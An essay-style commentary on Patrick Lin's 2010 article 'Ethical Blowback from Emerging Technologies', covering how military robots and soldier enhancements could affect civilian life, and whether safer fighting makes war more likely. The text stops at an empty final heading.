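# Patrick Lin's "Ethical Blowback from Emerging Technologies"

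## What the article is and the terms it uses

"Ethical Blowback from Emerging Technologies" is a 2010 article in which the philosopher Patrick Lin asks how new military technology may affect life away from the battlefield. He considers two cases: robots, and the drugs, implants and devices that could raise a soldier's abilities above the human norm. Lin claims that these technologies could have large, unintended effects on civilian society, and that they may defeat their own purpose, since a state that can fight with fewer losses may find it easier to go to war. He presents both claims as possibilities and says explicitly that he is not calling for a moratorium. He observes that debate about a new weapon usually begins with whether it breaks international law. His own questions are about weapons that may be legal and still change the society that builds them.

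Lin directs the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly). According to *Patrick Lin*, Cal Poly's page on his career, he was a post-doctoral associate at Dartmouth College from 2006 to 2009 and spent the following year as an ethics fellow at the US Naval Academy's Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership. The article dates from the end of that fellowship or shortly after, and the Office of Naval Research partly funded the work. In the article, Lin advises the military and expects it to listen.

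The article appeared in a December 2010 special issue of the *Journal of Military Ethics* on emerging military technologies (volume 9, number 4, pages 313–331). Lucas (2010) opened the issue with *Postmodern War*, asking how far the essayist Umberto Eco's 1991 predictions about the future of combat had come true. Barrett (2010) closed it with *Executive Summary and Command Brief*, which presents the findings of the Naval Academy's McCain Conference, "New Warriors/New Weapons". The Stockdale Center had written up these findings for the heads of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Lin had spoken on enhanced soldiers at the 2010 McCain Conference that April. Timothy Demy, George Lucas and Bradley Strawser later reprinted his article as chapter 5 of Routledge's *Military Ethics and Emerging Technologies*.

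The journal published the article as "Ethical Blowback from Emerging Technologies". Lin, an affiliate scholar at the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, posted an advance text on the centre's blog under the heading *Robots, Ethics & War*. That version is titled "Military 2.0: Ethical Blowback from Emerging Technologies", and Cal Poly's Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group still lists the journal paper under this longer title. Both versions have the same abstract.

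### Blowback

The word "blowback" comes from espionage. Chalmers Johnson, a scholar of Asia and former CIA consultant, traced its origin in *Blowback*, an essay he wrote for *The Nation* after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He found its first use in a CIA report of March 1954 on the coup that had removed Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, the year before. The Intercept quotes the report's warning that officers on such operations should always have in mind the possibility of "blowback against the United States".

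The report's date and subject fit a 200-page history by Donald Wilber, one of the coup's chief planners, whose last chapter covers what the CIA had learned. Johnson calls the report declassified, which may overstate how much the CIA disclosed. Byrne (2000), writing for the National Security Archive, which had sued for the history's release, says the agency had released only one sentence of it. The public could read the rest because a former official had given it to *The New York Times*.

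Secrecy is part of the meaning in this older use. Johnson's 2000 book defines blowback as the unintended consequences of policies that the government had hidden from the American people (the passage is reproduced in History News Network's *Chalmers Johnson's "Blowback" for the 21st Century*). When the consequences arrive, often as an act of revenge, the public does not know what provoked them.

In the advance text, Lin uses "blowback" for the "unintended and largely unanticipated effects" on civilian life of technologies first designed for military purposes. Unlike the spies' usage, his requires neither secrecy nor an enemy taking revenge. The effects need not even be bad, since Lin allows that disruption is sometimes harmless. He keeps the spies' image of something sent outwards that comes home. Lin writes as though this sense were already common, calling blowback the term "frequently invoked"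 for such effects, but he cites nobody who had used it that way.

"Largely unanticipated" in Lin's definition is better read as describing the people who commission and build the technology, who have a military problem to solve and do not plan for other effects. It cannot mean that no one has foreseen the effects, because Lin spends much of the article predicting them. Lin also uses "blowback" more broadly in his introduction, where the effects on society it covers include a slide into more frequent wars. Later, he uses the heading "civilian blowback" for changes in work, privacy, policing and the like, and discusses the frequency of war separately under "culture of war". The narrower sense is more useful because it keeps these two claims separate.

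Blowback also differs from public backlash, by which Lin means civilian protest or political pressure against a military programme. It would be blowback if a veteran's implant gave him an edge over other job applicants, and backlash if people campaigned to make the army stop fitting the implants.

### The loop between the military and society

Lin joins the two ideas in a feedback loop. Using force or developing a weapon raises ethical and policy problems that spill over into civilian life, and society in turn changes the military. His examples of society's influence on the military are the protests against the Iraq war and the detentions at Guantánamo Bay, the grassroots movement behind the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and the campaign, under way when he wrote, to regulate military drones.

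Lin says that he examines only the outward path. The return path still matters to his argument because it gives the military a reason to care about civilian side effects, even if an officer considers them someone else's responsibility. Lin's reason is that a public that suffers these effects can turn against the programme that caused them, so the military has its own interest in thinking ahead. He illustrates this claim but does not defend it. The landmine treaty shows that public pressure can affect a weapon, but that pressure came from the harm mines did to people in other countries. It provides little evidence about whether voters would punish an army for side effects at home, such as a disrupted labour market.

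Lin can more easily show that military technology reaches civilians at all. By his figures, the US government's research and development budget for 2010 was about $143 billion, of which about 60 per cent went to national defence and 20 per cent to health. One precedent he gives is the Internet, which grew out of ARPANET, a network that the United States developed in the 1960s. He says it was meant to let messages get through even if a nuclear attack knocked out the telephone and telegraph systems. Another is the global positioning system (GPS), which the Department of Defense created in the 1970s, chiefly to guide ballistic missiles, and which is now in cars and telephones. Civilians took over ARPANET and built most of today's Internet on top of it, whereas GPS hardly had to change for civilian use. Both are examples of dual use, the capacity of one technology to serve military and civilian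 ends.

Lin leaves it to historians to decide whether civilians would have invented these technologies anyway. He needs only the weaker claim that military laboratories have in fact shaped ordinary life, so that looking at what they are funding now gives some warning of what is coming. It is less clear how much warning, because his precedents all reached civilian use and we cannot tell from them what share of military projects do. The American projects he names as current in 2010 include cyborg insects, submersible aircraft and robots that would fuel themselves on battlefield waste, and few readers will expect all of these to reach civilian use.

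Lin's oldest precedent for moral alarm about a weapon is the crossbow. He says Pope Innocent II banned it in 1139 as "hated by God" because it let a barely trained man kill an armoured knight. Everyone ignored the ban. Lin adds that Magna Carta singled out crossbows as a threat to society in 1215, but the clause he quotes does not fully support this. It banishes foreign-born knights, sergeants and mercenaries along with the crossbowmen, so it seems aimed more at hired foreign soldiers than at a weapon. The papal ban is better evidence that people worried about a weapon's effect on the social order long before there were robots, and it also shows that a prohibition may achieve nothing.

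### Human enhancement

Lin uses "human enhancement" to mean giving a person an ability beyond the level that is typical, or statistically normal, for *Homo sapiens*. Therapy treats a condition that has pushed someone below that level. The same substance can be used for either. Anabolic steroids are therapy when they help a patient with muscular dystrophy regain strength lost to the disease, but enhancement when an athlete takes them to break records. Ritalin is therapy for a patient with attention-deficit disorder and enhancement for a healthy student who wants to concentrate for longer.

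Lin adds a second condition to separate enhancements from tools. A desktop computer or binoculars can extend what a person can do, but the person can put them down. An enhancement is either part of the body or so closely and constantly attached to it that the advantage is, in his phrase, "always-on". Carbon-fibre legs like those the South African runner Oscar Pistorius wore would qualify if a surgeon attached them to a healthy runner who wanted a competitive edge.

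This is close to how other philosophers use the term, though broader in one respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2025) gives the standard meaning as biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what health requires. The entry concludes from this that no technology is an enhancement in itself, because that depends on how it is used, and that a developer can nearly always justify the work by pointing to some therapeutic use. This matters for military research because it would be hard to determine which technologies a rule against "enhancement technologies" covers.

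Vaccination is the standard hard case for the distinction between therapy and enhancement. A vaccine raises resistance to disease above what the body had before, which looks like enhancement, yet most people regard it as ordinary medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious problem for any account that, like Lin's, draws the line at normal functioning. Lin grants that there are good reasons on both sides and assumes that the distinction works well enough for some cases. But he later takes a side by including anthrax vaccines, along with steroids and Ritalin, when he lists the health risks of military enhancements.

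Lin's examples also don't fit the definition of enhancement neatly. The Pentagon projects he lists include an exoskeleton for lifting heavy loads, a propulsion device for swimmers and binoculars that use the wearer's brain signals to pick out threats. A soldier can take all of these off, and Lin himself gives ordinary binoculars as an example of a mere tool. He replies that electronics keep shrinking, so a soldier may one day wear or have implanted what he carries today. Until then, much of the list is equipment, which raises fewer of Lin's worries because the army can ask for it back when a soldier's service ends. A change to the body raises the question of reversibility, or whether anyone can undo the enhancement when the soldier goes home.

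### Robots

Roboticists do not agree on what a robot is. Lin settles on an engineered machine that "senses, thinks, and acts", citing the roboticist George Bekey in support. Defining a robot as a computer with sensors and actuators (parts that let it move or exert force) would be too broad, he points out, because it would include a computer that can eject a disc. To think in Lin's sense, a machine must have some degree of autonomy, making at least some decisions for itself. This excludes any machine that a person controls entirely from a distance. Lin leaves room for robots that are biological or exist only as software.

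Lin counts the Predator, a US Air Force drone used in Iraq and Afghanistan, as a robot because it makes some navigational decisions on its own, although people do most of the flying. He does not count TALON SWORDS, a ground vehicle carrying a gun, because its manufacturer admits that it makes no decisions. He also excludes conventional landmines, which react to a footstep without thinking. The Phalanx, a gun fixed to a ship's deck, is a robot by his definition even though it cannot move around, because in automatic mode it finds, tracks and shoots down incoming missiles.

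The test is reasonable for asking who is responsible when a machine kills the wrong person, but less suited to asking whether safer fighting encourages war. In that case, distance from the enemy protects the soldier, and a remote-controlled gun provides distance just as an autonomous one does. If Lin's worry about easier wars is sound, it applies to TALON SWORDS as much as to the Predator.

### Why robots and enhanced soldiers belong together

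Lin discusses military robots, such as drones, together with human enhancements, such as stimulant pills, because he sees both as ways to create a better fighter. Engineers start with a machine and biomedical researchers with a human body, though the two approaches can meet, as in a bionic knee. Robots replace people in war and enhancements upgrade those who remain, so both affect the human side of fighting more directly than non-lethal weapons or cyberweapons do, though Lin thinks much of his discussion also applies to those weapons.

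The pairing of robots and enhancement is stronger for effects on civilian life than for the risk of more war. Critics had already argued that robots make war too easy, but Lin knew of nobody who had said the same of enhancement. He suspects that the advantage of a somewhat better soldier is too gradual to draw that criticism.

That charge draws on just-war theory, which addresses when a state may morally start a war and how it may fight one. One condition for starting a war is last resort, meaning that the alternatives must have failed first. Lin, who cites Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), takes this condition to rest on the view that war is a moral disaster. The worry is that a government that expects few casualties of its own will give up on the alternatives too soon.

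## How military technology could change civilian life

Lin first argues that enhanced soldiers and military robots could change civilian life even if wars became no more frequent. Soldiers would bring enhancements home in their bodies, and police forces, security firms and householders would buy robots of a kind that armies paid to develop.

### Enhanced soldiers come home

In the text on the Stanford Center for Internet and Society blog, Lin starts from the point that every soldier is a potential veteran. He counts about 23 million veterans in the United States, roughly one adult in ten, and another three million people in active or reserve service. He argues that the size of this population alone could make the blowback significant. He imagines veterans with super-strength who displace other workers or skew athletic contests. A job applicant with a brain implant that gives instant access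 to Google might consistently beat unenhanced rivals, and someone with superhuman hearing could eavesdrop unnoticed.

Lin also describes students and professors who use Ritalin to win places and tenure, and life-extending treatments that bankrupt pension schemes. Several of his scenarios come from a 2009 report on enhancement that he co-wrote. The Ritalin and life-extension scenarios depend little on military technology. Students can get Ritalin as civilians, for example.

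Another problem with the 23 million figure is that it counts everyone who has served, while the argument depends on how many come home enhanced. If the US forces discharged 5,000 enhanced people a year and each then worked for 40 years, the number at work would rise over those 40 years and level off at 200,000. That is under 1 per cent of 23 million and under 0.1 per cent of American adults. For enhanced veterans to make up even 1 per cent of adults, the forces would have to discharge about 57,500 of them a year. The 5,000 is only a guess, but "armies" of enhanced veterans could "suddenly" flood the workforce, as Lin describes, only if a mass enhancement programme were followed by a mass demobilisation.

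Small numbers of enhanced veterans could still matter in particular occupations. *Soldier Enhancement*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, discusses enhanced veterans who become police officers, security guards or mercenaries, where the military justification for enhancing them no longer applies. If a quarter of the hypothetical 200,000 joined American police forces, which employ roughly 800,000 officers, they would make up about one officer in sixteen. Lin's argument is stronger for a few occupations such as policing than for the workforce as a whole.

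### What armies use now

An enhancement gives veterans an advantage at work only if it outlasts their military service, and most enhancements now in use do not. An appendix to the French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) lists what the country's forces had at the time: substances to reduce fatigue and stress, heighten alertness, speed recovery and dull the pain of a serious injury, as well as vaccines and antimalarial drugs. Civilians could get all of these, over the counter or on prescription. The forces had no implants, while civilians could get an implanted chip that gave access to certain services. Civilians could also buy hunger suppressants, which the forces did not have.

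The picture in 2025 was similar. Casey, Pattyn and colleagues (*Human augmentation to deliver an enhanced and resilient people capability for Defence*, 2025) use modafinil as a simple example of a performance drug. Doctors prescribe it for narcolepsy, and it also keeps sleep-deprived soldiers awake. Casey and colleagues call non-invasive brain stimulation promising, but want more research on its side effects and long-term use. Davis, Dajee and Bhayana (*Augmentation Nation*, 2025) mention exoskeletons that soldiers are testing in combat simulations. Latheef (*Ethics of Human Enhancement Technologies (HET) in military operations*, 2026) still describes advanced militaries as investing in research on new ways to enhance soldiers.

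Modafinil wears off and a soldier can hand back an exoskeleton, so neither gives a veteran much of an edge over other job applicants. A drug is more likely to leave harm behind, and Casey and colleagues warn that some harms, such as psychiatric illness after psychotropic medication, may be permanent. De Boisboissel and Revue's *Enhancing soldiers*, the proceedings of a 2019 symposium in Paris, opens with a French general, Christian Thiébault, recalling that he and his legionnaires took modafinil, then experimental, in 1990 during the conflict over Kuwait. A debate about Gulf War syndrome followed some years later. Thiébault does not show that the drug made anyone ill. But for now, sick veterans and unanswered questions about what the army gave them seem a more likely form of blowback than veterans outcompeting civilians for jobs.

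### Whether the army may take an enhancement back

Lin does not propose a policy for enhancements that last. He lists questions for others to investigate, some of them about a "firewall for society":

- Should the military reserve some enhancements for elite teams, and could it forbid those teams to return to society?
- Should enhanced soldiers serve for a different length of time, and may recruiters offer a lasting enhancement as a reason to enlist?
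- Must every enhancement be reversible, should the military routinely reverse it on discharge, and may the veteran refuse?
- How safe must an enhancement be before use, and what will its ill effects cost the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the veterans' hospitals?

Some of these options conflict. Restricting enhancements to elite teams limits how many people have them, while offering recruits lifelong enhancements deliberately brings enhanced people into civilian society. Forbidding a team to return to civilian life would mean confining people who had done nothing wrong, and Lin does not explain how a democracy could justify that.

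Removing enhancements when soldiers are discharged would be a more practical firewall. In *The Ethical and Legal Significance of Super Soldiers*, Brown reports that specialists in security, law and ethics disagreed about this at an April 2023 conference. Some thought removal was necessary on moral or national security grounds, and that making it compulsory would also slow the spread of risky enhancements to police forces and the market. Others replied that removing a brain chip might cause memory loss or a change of personality. If an enhancement had repaired an old injury, removing it would disable the veteran again.

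The argument that former soldiers have a right to refuse to return or disable an augmentation rests on bodily integrity, since a brain implant may have become part of the person. Davis and colleagues report that the United States has no clear policy on whether it can order them to do so. They cite legal scholars who distinguish a prosthesis that a surgeon can remove from an enhancement that has become inseparable from its owner.

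Military officers are divided too. For *Neuroenhancements in the Military*, Sattler, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) surveyed 332 people, nearly all of them officers, who had attended a British staff college. About 24 per cent agreed that an enhancing implant remains military property and 27 per cent disagreed, with the rest nearer the middle. Similarly, 17 per cent agreed that it is dangerous for a soldier to keep an implant after leaving the military, and 22 per cent disagreed. But 96 per cent agreed that soldiers should learn before surgery whether they can keep the implant. Only about 28 per cent of those invited began the survey, so it is weak evidence of what officers in general think.

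In workshops before the survey, officers said it would be unfair to replace a prosthesis linked to the brain with an ordinary one. Sattler and colleagues compare this with research at Case Western Reserve University, where people who had tested advanced prosthetic hands had to give them back. Some said this was worse than losing their own hand. Their experience makes it hard to defend removing a device against someone's will once they have adapted to it, and is a good reason to settle the terms before surgery. Telling soldiers the terms in advance is not enough if refusing would damage their careers.

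Henschke, in *Militaries and the duty of care to enhanced veterans*, argues that the state has a duty to care for enhanced veterans for as long as they need it, and that enhancements may be permanent, persistent or protracted. Almost everyone at the conference Brown describes thought that care for American veterans was already inadequate. Better care would protect the veteran but would not help the rival applicant in Lin's example, because maintaining an implant preserves the advantage it gives.

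A few participants at the conference concluded that if an enhancement is so drastic that the government would later have to remove it, perhaps the government should not provide it.

### What governments have decided

France's Defence Ethics Committee has come closest to adopting that rule. It advises the forces to always seek reversibility and to prohibit any augmentation that could jeopardise a soldier's return to civilian life. One of its hypothetical examples is a soldier with a prosthetic arm that is also a weapon and cannot be removed. Its opinion covers only interventions that cross the "body barrier", which excludes most exoskeletons. The armed forces minister, Florence Parly, said that invasive augmentations such as implants were not currently planned, but CNN (2020) also quoted her as saying that the opinion "isn't set in stone".

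In its 2024 strategy, NATO puts more weight on consent than the French committee does. It says that its members will use enhancements on their personnel only with "explicit and informed consent", whereas the committee lets commanders override consent in defined cases. NATO is more permissive about reversibility, which it treats as an essential consideration but not as a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable use. It also wants members to identify early any risk to a veteran's reintegration, including addiction, isolation and discrimination. These principles still need to be worked out in practice, and for a conference in October 2025, NATO (2025) was still asking participants how to define human enhancement.

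Other countries have decided less. Canada's defence research agency published an ethics framework in 2017. Sattler and colleagues call it the first major national one, and in 2022 they found no British or American equivalent. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human augmentation* carries a disclaimer that it is not official policy. In October 2025, Davis and colleagues found that the United States still had no unified strategy.

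The French and NATO principles mainly protect the soldier. Neither set has a rule for civilians who lose jobs to enhanced veterans. Later writers also tend to see the veteran as the one at risk. Davis and colleagues want discrimination law to cover people with augmented abilities, and they fear that employers could obtain data from veterans' implants and use it against them. *Soldier Enhancement* includes a warning that barring enhanced veterans from police or security work might be unlawful discrimination. A government wanting Lin's firewall would have to overcome these objections.

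### Robots in policing and security

Lin expects military robots to enter civilian life, as the Jeep and the Humvee did, especially for jobs that military and civilian users share, such as surveillance and security. By 2010 robots were guarding borders and buildings, and people could buy home security robots that fired pepper spray or paintballs. He expects later machines to recognise faces, smell drugs, see through walls and look up the financial or medical records of anyone they encounter.

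Lin's first legal question is when surveillance by a robot becomes a search. American police usually need a warrant for a search but not for mere surveillance, and a robot that can detect a weapon under someone's clothes blurs the difference. The courts were better prepared for this than Lin implies. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court had already ruled that police conduct a search when they point a thermal imager at a house. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), it ruled that attaching a GPS tracker to a suspect's car is also a search. GPS is one of Lin's own examples of military technology. The *Kyllo* ruling applies to devices that are not in general public use, so its protection could weaken as civilians buy the same sensors.

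Lin also raises questions about privacy at home, liability and work. People may confide in a robot that looks human, and a networked robot could give the government access to their homes. The law of war shields armies from liability for some unintended civilian deaths, but that immunity would not cover a security robot that ran over a child. Robots may save lives by replacing soldiers, but they may put guards out of work.

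Some of the technology that police and border agencies have since used came from the military. US Customs and Border Protection has flown unarmed Predator B drones, a version of the Air Force's Reaper, since 2005. It sent one over Minneapolis during protests in 2020 and flew them over Los Angeles during protests in 2025. In 2016 Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot, a type of machine the British Army pioneered in Northern Ireland in 1972. San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, but reversed the decision a week later after public protest. The Dallas machine was remotely controlled, so it would not count as a robot under Lin's definition, but it raises the questions about force and liability that he had in mind.

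Other police machines are civilian products. When police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018, they relied largely on models from DJI, a Chinese company known for consumer camera drones. New York's police tried out Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, dropped it in 2021 after public criticism and brought it back in 2023. Spot is a commercial product, but the US military paid for the company's earlier BigDog, which is on Lin's list of military robots. A person under surveillance has the same privacy complaint whoever developed the machine, but the machine's origin matters for Lin's claim that military research drives these changes.

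### When the technology comes from civilians

The strongest objection to Lin's first argument is that much technology now moves from civilian to military use. Both sides in Ukraine have used consumer drones for reconnaissance and to drop grenades. In 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for AI that grew out of commercial products. According to Casey and colleagues, most Western countries have also given up military drug production and now rely on the commercial market.

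Casey and colleagues also describe a case in which that market stopped a military invention. French researchers combined modafinil with a second drug and found that the mixture preserved people's mental performance better through 40 hours without sleep. A spin-off company bought the patent, but other compounds then looked more promising for treating patients, and the company never produced the mixture. Nobody else could legally make it because of the patent.

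Lin partly anticipates the objection by noting that civilian inventions, such as an electronic contact lens, can also serve military purposes. But he does not consider how this affects his premise that military research shows society what is coming. If an army buys technology that civilians already have, its purchases give them no early warning. Lin's budget figures cover only government spending on research, and American companies were already spending more on research than the government in 2010.

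The objection weakens the argument about veterans less, because a veteran comes home with an implant regardless of who invented it. The argument depends only on whether civilians can get the same enhancements, and sometimes they cannot. The French military medical service may prescribe substances before regulators have approved them for sale, so a soldier could receive a drug some years before a civilian. Military funding also still matters for technologies with little commercial demand, such as large armed drones. Lin's premise can therefore hold for particular technologies, but each one needs its own evidence.

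### Why Lin does not treat these effects as reasons to stop

Lin says that civilian blowback presents challenges for society to confront, but is not in itself an argument against developing robots or enhancements. He compares it to the trouble the Internet caused over copyright, privacy, security and the survival of ordinary shops, which few people take as a reason it should never have been built. He wants society to prepare earlier. He points out that the Human Genome Project began in 1990, and Congress took another 18 years to pass a law against genetic discrimination.

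The comparison shows only that a technology can cause serious disruption and still be worth having. We know this about the Internet in hindsight, and a particular implant might turn out worse. People can also stop using a website more easily than they can have a brain implant removed. Lin's position leaves room for refusing a particular enhancement, since he asks whether some should be off limits to most soldiers and how safe they must be before use. The French committee keeps research open but rules out augmentations that would prevent a soldier from returning to civilian life.

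## Whether safer fighting makes war more likely

Lin's second claim is that if machines take the risks soldiers used to take, a government loses one of its reasons to stay at peace. Lin attributes this worry to four critics of military robots, who do not all make the same argument.

### What the critics argue

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, is mainly concerned with democracies. *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2022) quotes his 2008 chapter at length. Asaro observes that a leader who wants a war has to persuade the public that few of its own soldiers will die, so leaders have learned to prefer safer ways of fighting and to pay for technology that makes fighting safer still. He fears that robots will help them "take an unwilling nation into war". The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, whom Blanchard and Taddeo also quote, says one of the greatest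 inhibitors of military action is the "body-bag count", meaning the bodies that come home, which may be a small share of the dead.

Lin's citation of Robert Sparrow is less apt. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) lists the effect of robots on the "threshold of conflict" as one of several open questions, then sets it aside to ask who would be responsible for a robot's war crime. Two years later, in *Predators or Plowshares*, Sparrow (2009) made the argument Lin needs. He suspects that the United States wants unmanned weapons partly because it believes its public will not tolerate casualties, which limits its use of force abroad. He writes that governments might be much more willing to go to war if machines did most of the fighting. Lin's fourth citation is Borenstein's *The Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

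In the interview *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, Asaro (2010) discusses an example that was current when Lin's article appeared, arguing that drones gave the United States a lethal presence in Pakistan that it could not otherwise have had. The alternatives were to get Pakistan's open consent, extend the Afghan war across the border, commit an act of war against Pakistan, or risk pilots and commandos in secret raids. Casualties were only one of these obstacles, so the case does not isolate their effect. It does show that the worry about safer fighting making war more likely should cover more than declared wars.

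The argument can be set out in steps:

1. The prospect of losing its own soldiers discourages a government from starting a war.
2. Robots reduce the losses that a government expects.
3. No other cost rises enough to replace the lost restraint.
4. Governments with robots will therefore start some wars that they would otherwise have avoided.
5. The harm from those extra wars will outweigh the lives that robots save.
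6. There is therefore a strong reason not to develop military robots.

Lin supports the first step with the psychology of incentives and with classical economics, in which demand for a product falls as its price rises. He also quotes the Confederate general Robert E. Lee, who thought it good that war is terrible because otherwise "we would grow too fond of it". These arguments make the direction of the effect plausible but don't show how large it is. Soldiers' deaths are also only one deterrent to war. The leaders who choose war seldom die in it, and they may still fear defeat, expense or retaliation even when their soldiers are safer.

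The argument also applies to technologies other than robots. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* has since extended it to human enhancement. It groups enhancement with artificial intelligence and cyber operations as technologies that can make the use of force more likely even while they reduce the risk to individuals.

### The duty to spare soldiers

Bradley Strawser's defence of drones, *Moral Predators* (2010), appeared in the same special issue as Lin's article. Strawser argues that a commander needs a good reason to order someone to face a lethal risk, and has none if a drone could do the job equally well. A state therefore has a duty to use drones if it can do so without fighting less justly. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) notes that the argument applies only if the war itself is just.

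The same post on the Blog of the APA argues that a state would also be obliged to deploy autonomous weapons if they could follow the laws of war as well as human-operated drones do. Fewer people would then suffer the psychological harm of deciding to kill, and fewer young adults would bear the guilt of wrongful killings.

Strawser and the critics could both be right, because the duty he defends applies once a just war is under way, while the critics are asking which wars will begin. But drones bought to protect soldiers in a just war, such as a war of self-defence, will also be available to the next government, which may want to fight an unjust one.

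Fear of casualties is also an unreliable check on war, because it can prevent wars that might be justified. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, the United States withdrew from Somalia, and the following spring it resisted sending a stronger United Nations force to Rwanda during the genocide. If robots had made intervention in Rwanda safer, the United States might have been more willing to support it, and that might have saved a great many lives. The critics therefore need to show that most of the extra wars would be bad ones.

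### Lin's reply

Lin takes the worry seriously but thinks the argument behind it may rule out too much. In the text on the Stanford Center for Internet and Society blog, he repeats a reply from a 2008 report he co-wrote. If we should avoid anything that makes war more bearable, we should also give up body armour and battlefield medicine. At the extreme, we should fight with primitive weapons and acid, so that nobody would go to war except as a last resort. Lin calls this position "counterintuitive at best and dangerously foolish at worst", especially as other countries are unlikely to disarm in the same way.

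*The Sort of War They Deserve* (Banta, 2018) describes theorists of air power between the world wars who held a similar view. The Italian Giulio Douhet argued that bombers should attack cities, and some theorists claimed that bringing war to civilians would end it quickly, if not prevent it. Britain and the United States eventually made this thinking part of their official doctrine. The expectation of terrible bombing did not prevent the Second World War, and the bombing killed enormous numbers of civilians. This supports Lin's view that making war worse is a bad way to prevent it.

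But his reply refutes only the rule that nobody should ever reduce the losses from war, and the critics do not need that rule. Someone can oppose a cut in tobacco tax because more people would smoke without wanting cigarettes to be as expensive as possible. Similarly, a critic can accept armour and medicine, which save many lives and probably encourage few wars, and still object to a technology that might bring a government's expected losses close to zero. The causal claim that lower losses lead to more wars could also still be true, since an unwelcome implication cannot show that a prediction is false. Lin nearly admits this when he says it is unclear how literally, or to what degree, we should take the argument.

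Lin does not weigh the lives saved by safer fighting against the harm of more frequent wars. Suppose that a country without robots would fight ten wars, each killing 1,000 of its own people and 5,000 others. With robots, it would lose only 100 of its own people in each war, but it would fight fifteen.

| | Without robots | With robots |
|---|---|---|
| Wars | 10 | 15 |
| Own deaths | 10,000 | 1,500 |
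| Other deaths | 50,000 | 75,000 |
| All deaths | 60,000 | 76,500 |

The country's own deaths fall by 85 per cent, while total deaths rise by more than a quarter. A government that counted only its own dead would call the robots a success until it was fighting a hundred wars. But the robots would increase total deaths once there were twelve wars, though not at eleven. Wallach, in an essay for the IEET, thinks that one expansionist leader who expects no losses is enough to refute the claim that robots save lives in the long run. With these numbers, refuting that claim would take two extra wars, or one unusually deadly one.

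The result depends heavily on the assumption that each war still kills 5,000 others. If better aim cut that figure to below 3,900, total deaths would fall even with fifteen wars. Asaro, who wants a ban on autonomous lethal weapons, gives some reason to think this is possible. He observes that conventional air strikes and commando raids in Afghanistan had killed far more civilians than drones had, partly because there were fewer armed drone missions and partly because commandos who fear for their lives shoot sooner. But he also believes military technology has tended to move risk from soldiers to civilians, in which case the figure could rise.

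### Whether the objection belongs to just-war theory

Blanchard and Taddeo reject the argument as an application of just-war theory. The theory requires proportionality, meaning that the good a war does must justify the harm it causes. They point out that this is hard to judge even for one war, and they think there is no reliable way to judge it for a series of future wars, each affecting the next. Their warning fairly applies to the table above, which shows how the harms could add up but can't establish that they will.

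Blanchard and Taddeo also argue that the requirement of last resort applies to leaders rather than weapons. If a government has not properly tried the alternatives, its war is unjust whether or not it uses robots. That is correct, but someone deciding whether to fund the robots needs to know whether leaders will break the rule more often once they have them. Blanchard and Taddeo call this an empirical question and do not claim that the answer is no.

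Their third point is that new weapons change what counts as war, so comparing the number of wars before and after they are introduced may mean little. For example, counting the drone campaign in Pakistan as a war makes drones look like a cause of war, but excluding it omits what Asaro objects to. It would be better to count uses of force and the people they kill.

### Why Lin does not ask for a halt

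Lin introduces the argument by saying that it "does suggest we should not pursue such technologies", unlike civilian blowback, which he says is no reason to stop. Yet he concludes that he is calling neither for a moratorium nor "even necessarily" for limits on development. The two statements are compatible if the risk of more war is a reason against the technologies but not a decisive one. Lin also thinks their benefits may be irresistible and asks whether it is already too late to stop.

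But he never explains why the benefits should outweigh the risks. He asks whether we ought to develop the technologies at all and leaves the question open, so his refusal to call for a moratorium does not follow from his discussion of war. He also doesn't discuss the options between a halt and no limits. Sparrow proposes several: restricting how far and how long unmanned weapons can travel, keeping armed ones away from other countries' borders in peacetime, and capping the destructive power of long-range ones. Sparrow admits that inspectors would struggle to verify such limits, because new software can greatly change what a weapon does without any change to its hardware.

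### Other countries' robots

Lin adds the problem of proliferation to the argument. By his count, more than 40 countries besides the United States already had military robots in 2010, including China, Russia, Pakistan and Iran, so any advantage is temporary. Each country has good reason to arm itself against the others, but the resulting arms race keeps tensions high and may prevent lasting peace. In *Robots at War*, a newsletter article from winter 2008, Sharkey also saw the start of an arms race that would be difficult to stop.

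The spread of cheap drones can lower barriers to war by making it harder to identify an attacker. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles struck Saudi oil facilities, and world oil prices rose by 20 per cent. The Houthi rebels in Yemen claimed responsibility, but *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* cites evidence that Iranian proxies in Iraq launched the attack. This doubt limited how the United States and its allies could respond. An attacker that can avoid blame may have less to fear from retaliation, regardless of the risk to its own soldiers.

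Proliferation could also restore some of the restraint that robots remove. Gartzke argues in *Blood and Robots* that if fighting kills few people, the participants will look for new ways to inflict harm. Lin expects the same. Enemies who cannot reach the drones may attack their operators or American cities. He cites al-Qaida's claim that it attacked the CIA to avenge drone strikes. That bombing, at a base in Afghanistan in December 2009, killed seven Americans. If such attacks became common, a government's own losses would not fall as far as it had hoped. This could restrain the government only if it foresaw the attacks before going to war.

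Lin also considers whether a large military advantage might deter the other side from fighting at all, as nuclear weapons seem to have prevented total war between the powers that hold them. Machine guns and cruise missiles have no such record, and Lin leaves open which group robots belong to. Robots are probably more like cruise missiles, since an enemy can hope to survive them and hit back. But threats to use robots could still be more believable because robots are cheap to use. Amy Zegart surveyed more than 250 foreign military officers for *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2020) and concluded that a state's ability to keep up drone strikes at low cost could make its threats more credible. Officers' opinions are only indirect evidence of what would deter their governments.

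### Evidence about voters and leaders

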